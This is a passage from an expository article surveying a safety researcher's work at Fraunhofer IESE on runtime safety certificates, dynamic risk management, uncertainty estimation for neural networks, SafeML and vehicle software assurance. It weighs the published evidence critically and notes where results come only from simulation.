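The leader's speed could also be wrong because somebody has forged the message. Schneider worked on this connection between safety and security throughout the period. In 2015 he and four co-authors published the short article *Five Major Reasons Why Safety and Security Haven't Married (Yet)*. With a larger group, he wrote papers in 2017 and 2020 on engineering patterns for the car industry, which are reusable solutions that cover both safety and security. dblp also lists a German article from 2017 on safety and security in autonomous systems.

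In EMC2, the partners added attacks to fault trees as another kind of basic event. In the platooning case, a tree could then include both "sensor fault" and "forged radio message" as causes of an overstated speed, and engineers would see that a second sensor protects only against the fault. The partners describe both qualitative and quantitative analysis of such trees, but the quantitative kind is harder to trust. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails from experience with thousands of others, but an attacker chooses when to attack, and one successful method may work on every truck of the same model.

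DEIS continued this work, and the second version of ODE gained a package for security. *Engineering Framework for the Generation and Integration of Digital Dependability Identities*, a DEIS white paper which Schneider wrote with nine co-authors, applies this package to the driver-health system. They drew attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into the steps that could achieve it. One goal was to trigger an emergency brake without authorisation, and another was to obtain the driver's private data. The trees for the emergency brake extend down to the car's embedded Linux operating system.

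An attack tree helps designers, but a truck on the road needs another way to recognise a forged certificate. Armengaud and colleagues wanted the driver-health system to use cryptography to confirm who had sent a message and to prevent tampering. This would stop an outsider from posing as the leader, but it would not protect against an attacker who had taken control of the leader, because any false speed it sent would carry a valid signature.

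### B-space and working monitors

In 2018 Schneider and Trapp fitted certificates and DDIs into a much larger scheme they called B-space, a collection of linked computer models that machines use to manage themselves during operation. The models mirror the "A-space", the real world of vehicles, machines and people.

Schneider and Trapp sorted the models by scope, from a single machine to a joint task to an entire industry, and by time horizon. On a motorway, one model might react within milliseconds to prevent a collision, another might plan the order in which cars merge over the next minute, and a third might collect data on near misses from a fleet so that developers could improve the software. ConSerts cover only a small part of this scheme, the safety of one joint task at the present moment.

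The two authors also distinguished machines that can stop for a safety check from those that cannot. A farmer can leave the tractor and baler standing while the machines compare certificates, and can confirm some points by hand. Cars approaching a crossroads have to finish the check while moving, with no help from the driver, so most of the baler example does not carry over directly to traffic.

Nobody had built a complete B-space, and Schneider and Trapp regarded fully automatic safety assurance as a distant vision. They recommended starting with simple models of single systems, which certification authorities are more likely to accept. Companies would also have to agree on common formats for many kinds of models, and they had not yet done so even for certificates.

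Work at IESE on the simpler models continued. *Live in ConSerts* (Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos, 2021) presented a tool that turns a ConSert into a working monitor. Schneider was not an author, but the tool implements his certificates. It generates the monitor in Rust, a language designed to prevent many common memory errors, for anything from a microcontroller to a cloud server. Generating the code automatically avoids mistakes a programmer might make when translating the certificate by hand. The three tried the tool on a manufacturing task with a robot in FabOS, a project funded by the German economics ministry. Their abstract describes this as a feasibility test and gives no figures for speed, memory use or missed faults.

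In a factory, software checks whether the certificates of the grouped machines are compatible, and only then installs the monitors. *Evaluation Time*, part of Fraunhofer IESE's documentation for practitioners, describes how each monitor then collects evidence from its own machine and the guarantees sent by the others, takes a majority vote over the most recent readings, and sends out the guarantees it can currently give.

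The vote prevents a single bad reading from interrupting the work. It also delays the response to a real fault, because with a window of five readings, three have to be bad before the monitor withdraws a guarantee. Engineers have to include this delay in the reaction time. In the platooning illustration, each tenth of a second of delay would add almost 3 m to the gap.

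## Managing risk during operation and assuring machine learning, 2017–2026

A ConSert shows what a truck and its partners can guarantee, but not how dangerous the traffic around them is. A faulty distance sensor is a serious risk when the truck is a few metres behind another vehicle, but hardly any risk on an empty road. From 2017, Schneider worked increasingly on ways for a machine to judge its current situation in addition to its partners.

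Machine learning made this more urgent. Nobody can specify exactly what a pedestrian looks like in every camera image, so developers train a neural network on examples. Safety engineers then have no complete specification to test against and no readable program to inspect.

### From a supervisor to safety awareness

In 2017 Schneider and two co-authors proposed a way round this problem. A separate channel, called a safety supervisor, would monitor the main function and intervene when its behaviour would be unsafe. Engineers could then concentrate their proof on the supervisor instead of the neural network. A good supervisor is hard to design because it has to step in early enough to help but not so often that the vehicle becomes useless. The three researchers offered a framework with exchangeable parts and filled it in for one case, using the ISO standard for systems that reduce forward collisions.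 *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019), an independent Swedish paper, also divides an automated vehicle into a main channel and a supervisor.

Two papers at the same conference in 2018 took the idea further. *A Context-Aware, Confidence-Disclosing and Fail-Operational Dynamic Risk Assessment Architecture* (Feth, Adler and Schneider, 2018) proposed that risk assessment should consider the context, disclose its level of confidence and keep working after a fault. *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (Trapp, Weiß and Schneider, 2018) described a system that monitors itself, evaluates safety models while it runs and adapts its behaviour accordingly. The paper applied this to a single car, so the approach no longer depended on cooperation between machines.

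Trapp's new institute in Munich continued this work separately. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, Weiss and Trapp (2019) argued that autonomous systems could not be developed at reasonable cost under strict worst-case assumptions. The Kaiserslautern group calls its own scheme dynamic risk management.

### The loop

Schneider and colleagues described the scheme in their 2024 overview as a loop, which they compare to the way a person handles a dangerous machine. For an automated car following another on a wet road, it would work roughly like this:

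1. **Monitor.** The car collects data on the road, the other vehicles and its own components.
2. **Assess the risk.** A model estimates how likely an accident is in this situation and how severe it would be, for the behaviour the car intends.
3. **Assess the capabilities.** Another model, for which IESE uses ConSerts, determines what the car can guarantee at present, such as a stopping distance.
4. **Plan.** The system compares the two results and chooses safe settings that cost as little performance as possible, for example a longer gap or a lower speed.
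5. **Act.** The car applies the settings, and the loop begins again.

The loop supplements the main function's safety rules. For example, the car might keep its distance according to the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, whose parameters developers normally fix in advance. Human drivers break these rules quite often, so a car that always obeys them can seem overcautious. The loop would adjust the parameters to the situation.

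In the platooning illustration, assuming the hardest possible braking by the leader added 16 m to the gap. A risk model that could reliably rule out such braking would remove the need for those 16 m. If the model were wrong and the leader did brake that hard, the follower would hit the stationary leader at about 45 km/h.

### Estimating risk with SINADRA

Feth's 2020 doctoral thesis rated collision risk with measures that work in any situation and therefore leave out the road layout, the weather, the traffic rules and how road users react to each other. The same year, Reich and Trapp presented an extension called SINADRA (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment), which includes such factors. Schneider did not co-write that paper, but he presented SINADRA in his January 2022 talk and helped apply it.

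SINADRA uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities with arrows from each quantity to those it influences and a table of probabilities for each. Suppose a warehouse robot approaches a worker. The worker has a 40% chance of stepping in front of the robot if their next task is across the aisle, and a 2% chance if it is on the near side. The system assigns a 90% probability to the task being on the near side. The probability that the worker steps out is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 5.8%.

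These invented numbers illustrate two features of the method. The network gives a much lower probability than a worst-case design, which would assume the worker will step out. Doubt about the input also raises the result, since a system sure of the task would have calculated 2%.

The result depends on whether the diagram contains the right arrows. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which also uses Bayesian networks, warns that a simplified network can be inaccurate when several of its quantities depend on a common variable. Fog, for example, can affect both a camera and a laser scanner. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of obstacles. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 cases. But if there is fog 5% of the time and each sensor misses 15% of obstacles in fog, both miss the same obstacle about 11 times in 10,000, even though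 each still misses 1% on average. A Bayesian network can account for this only if its developers think to include fog.

Other groups have used different models. *ReSonAte* (2021) calculates risk from diagrams that trace how a threat can become an accident and which safeguards lie in between. In a driving simulator, its estimated likelihood of a collision correlated strongly with the collisions that occurred. This suggests that a machine can estimate risk while it drives, but the test covered only this model and no real traffic. *LADRI* (2024) uses machine learning to predict risk, while *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) relies on measurable quantities such as the robot's speed instead of calculating the probability of a dangerous scenario.

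### Hitachi's warehouse robots

IESE tried SINADRA and ConSerts together in a project with Hitachi on robots that share a warehouse with people. *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (Reich, Gerber and colleagues, 2022), with Schneider as fourth author, reports that existing safety concepts either keep robots and people apart or draw a risk area around each worker and stop any robot whose planned path crosses it. Designers size the area for the worst case, so a robot may stop for somebody who is walking away from it.

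The new concept estimates where the worker is likely to go, using information such as their current task or how people have moved at that spot before. Fraunhofer IESE reports a predicted 20% reduction in the robots' movement time when people and robots move in similar directions.

This is the most concrete performance figure for the scheme, but it comes from favourable cases, in which the person walks the same way as the robot and so is less likely to cross its path. Fraunhofer IESE states that the partners evaluated the concept using an example in simulation. The institute's two accounts give no figures for near misses, so they support the claim of efficiency much better than that of safety.

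In August 2023 Adler said in a Fraunhofer press release, *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), that dynamic risk management worked "very well" in simple environments like warehouses and that Hitachi planned to equip its driverless forklifts with it. The press release was about LOPAAS, a project he managed, in which IESE worked with Fraunhofer IKS and the University of York. The partners wanted to extend the method to robotaxis and to software that drives private cars on motorways. IESE contributed the risk management, IKS worked on recognising situations with AI and monitoring the uncertainty, and York worked on the safety argument.

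Traffic is harder to model than a warehouse because an employer knows what its workers are supposed to be doing, while a robotaxi's operator does not know where passing cyclists are going. Adler gave the example of a pedestrian appearing on the left at the same moment as a cyclist on the right. The team wanted to use causal Bayesian networks, whose arrows represent cause and effect, to weigh such risks together. The project was due to end in June 2024.

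### The uncertainty wrapper

All these estimates depend on what the machine perceives, and in a modern vehicle a neural network usually does the perceiving. Such a network can be wrong while reporting a very high confidence. IESE's uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds an existing network and produces a separate estimate of how likely its output is to be wrong. Michael Kläs and others at the institute developed it. Schneider explained in his 2022 talk that it distinguishes three causes of uncertainty:

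- **Model fit.** The network makes some errors even under good conditions, because what it has learned is imperfect.
- **Input quality.** Rain, darkness or distance makes a particular image harder to interpret.
- **Scope compliance.** The network may be operating somewhere its developers never intended, such as a country with different road signs.

The wrapper treats the network as a black box. Its developers need a representative set of labelled images, which they sort with a decision tree by conditions such as rain. If a pedestrian detector were wrong in 3% of images taken in dry weather and 12% of those taken in rain, the wrapper would report a higher uncertainty whenever the rain sensor detected rain. A separate model checks whether the network is being used within its intended scope, for instance from the GPS position.

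The rest of the loop can use this figure. In a platoon, high uncertainty would lower the assessed capability of the sensors, and the trucks would increase the distance between them. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty is often so high that the machine would react too frequently. One remedy is to combine estimates over time, since detecting the same pedestrian in ten successive images is more credible than detecting them once.

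### SafeML and its tests

Researchers at the University of Hull and IESE introduced SafeML in 2020. It deals only with scope, comparing the data a network receives in operation with its training data. For each feature, such as brightness, it plots the share of values that lies below each level. If 30% of the training images but 60% of the current ones fall below a certain brightness, the two curves are 0.3 apart at that point. The largest such gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, one of several measures SafeML can use. When the distance exceeds a threshold, the machine stops relying on the network and, for example, calls a human operator.

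Its developers had not explained how to choose the threshold or how much data to collect first. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022), with Schneider as last author, set out a procedure for both. The researchers used a driving simulator in which cars followed a safe, moderate or dangerous driving profile. The dangerous cars drove 30% above the speed limit, ignored every traffic sign and kept no distance from other cars. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the data and measured how far correctly and incorrectly classified data lay from the training data.

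| Classifier | Mean distance, correct | Mean distance, incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.019 | 0.083 |
| Random forest | 0.034 | 0.107 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 0.058 | 0.177 |

The errors lay three to four times as far away, which supports the basic idea. To decide how much data to use, the team calculated how many samples a statistical test needs to detect a difference of the expected size. The highest result was 91. They added a 30% margin and rounded up to 120, which is four seconds of data at 30 images per second.

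A car at 50 km/h travels more than 50 m in the four seconds before the first batch is complete, so SafeML can detect that the car has driven into unfamiliar conditions but not that it has just misread one sign.

The test of the thresholds was also quite easy. A batch counted as correct if the classifier got at least 96 of its 120 samples right, and as incorrect only if it got all of them wrong. Batches in between, which a real monitor would also have to judge, were excluded. Even so, the balance between true and false alarms was much worse for the dangerous profile than for the moderate one.

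Farhad and colleagues obtained a better result with photographs of German traffic signs. Their network was 99.73% accurate, which left too few errors to study, so they removed one class of sign from its scope, and accuracy fell to 97.5%. A suitable threshold then completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. But most of the errors were signs of the missing class, and an unfamiliar sign is easier to detect than a mistake about a familiar one. The team also measured distance in the network's last layer instead of in the raw images, so this version of SafeML needs access to the network's internals, although they present the method as independent of the model.

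In *StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022), another paper with Schneider as last author, Akram, Ambekar and colleagues extended SafeML to forecasts. They predicted share prices and found that errors grew as the prices moved away from the training data. For Google and JP Morgan shares, their limit on distance correctly sorted all 24 periods by whether their errors were acceptable. But they derived the limit from a curve fitted to the validation data and reported the result on the same kind of data, so this doesn't show how well the limit would work on new prices.

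### Schneider's advice on machine learning

At a workshop on dependable computing on 20 January 2022, Schneider advised engineers to use machine learning only "when there is no acceptable conventional solution" and to keep that part of the system as small as possible. He said they should still write a specification, even an incomplete one, because it helps them select training data, test the network and build a supervisor. He also said that no accepted state of practice existed, and that techniques for explaining a network's decisions can improve the network but cannot assure that it will always work.

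The 2024 overview concludes that the architecture should make other channels responsible for safety, since nobody can produce strong evidence that a learned component will always function as intended. The same year, Fraunhofer IESE's magazine quoted Schneider as saying that the group had increasingly turned to assuring systems with AI, especially neural networks. He called the uncertainty wrapper a kind of digital twin and described a pharmaceutical project, RNAuto, in which each production device has its own digital twin so that people can intervene if quality deviates.

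One objection to dynamic risk management is that the risk model may itself be learned, and would then need assurance too. Schneider and colleagues accept much of this, writing that parts of dynamic risk management may not reach the integrity that safety standards require, and that it is an open research question whether safety measures for AI models can be as effective as those for conventional software.

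They propose layered protection for the risk model. Sophisticated layers, perhaps using AI, handle almost every situation. A simple conventional mechanism behind them is responsible for safety, but ideally it hardly ever has to act.

This is a sound principle, but it limits how much the risk model can improve performance. If the last layer enforces the worst-case gap between two trucks, the trucks can never drive closer together. If it permits a shorter gap and the leader brakes harder than predicted, emergency braking at the assumed strength cannot prevent a collision. Designers would have to show that the last layer is sufficient at the shorter distance, perhaps with stronger brakes, or accept that safety partly depends on the risk model. The layered design works best where stopping is quick and harmless, as it usually is for a warehouse robot.

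*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile*, a March 2026 talk on warehouse robots, makes a more basic criticism of the analysis behind all the layers. It concludes that three assumptions in the classical standards fail for learning robots in very large numbers: that engineers can specify behaviour fully at design time, list the possible faults and validate the system once. Schneider would agree that the first fails, but his certificates still begin with fault trees. The talk instead recommends looking for control actions that are unsafe in a particular context, including those that occur when nothing has failed.

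### Updating the safety argument itself

In Schneider's scheme, a machine adapts its behaviour while the argument that experts approved stays the same. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) use operating data to update confidence in the argument. They work at Trapp's institute, Fraunhofer IKS, so this is more a related approach than an outside assessment.

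Their example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The method divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* successes and *s* failures, they are

*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

For the cone detector this gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The team then added some uncertainty by hand, because the test images might not have been representative.

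During operation, a monitor examines ten images at a time and records a violation for each image in which the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. Two violations in ten would give a belief of 0.67 and a disbelief and uncertainty of 0.17 each. The method combines these values with the earlier opinion. Good results raise the belief slowly, but a violation lowers it immediately, and by more than an ordinary statistical update would. In the simulation, belief in the claim fell after violations and recovered slowly.

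Herd and colleagues can count missed cones because the simulator provides the position of every cone. On a real road, this would require another sensor or a later check by people. They also assume that successive groups of images are independent, although a cone hidden behind another may stay hidden for several seconds. They name the choice of thresholds and the computing effort as further difficulties. Unlike a ConSert alone, the method could still show a fleet operator that support for an approved argument was weakening.

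### Vehicle software in 2026

In late 2026, IESE announced two projects that again deal with the safety case during development. Both concern software-defined vehicles, cars whose functions manufacturers can add or change through software. The announcements quote Reich and do not mention a role for Schneider.

AI4SDV has more than 50 partners, who want to build an open set of AI tools for developing vehicle software. According to idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (28 October 2026), they expect AI to support up to 80% of engineering tasks in the long term. They also want to cut errors in the first complete versions of functions by more than 30%. IESE is studying how AI can extract safety knowledge from standards, help analyse the effects of a change and link safety cases. It is also studying how engineers can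 check and correct the results. Reich said there was little point in developing software faster if the safety case lagged behind by months.

Mod2SDV deals with software updates. *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (idw, 2 December 2026) describes software that would determine which safety evidence remains valid after a change and which tests engineers have to repeat. IESE is scientific co-lead of the work package on processes and safety verification. The aim is close to that of the digital dependability identity, and the software would also address Munk's complaint about repeated documentation. The project has only recently started, and both announcements describe goals rather than results.
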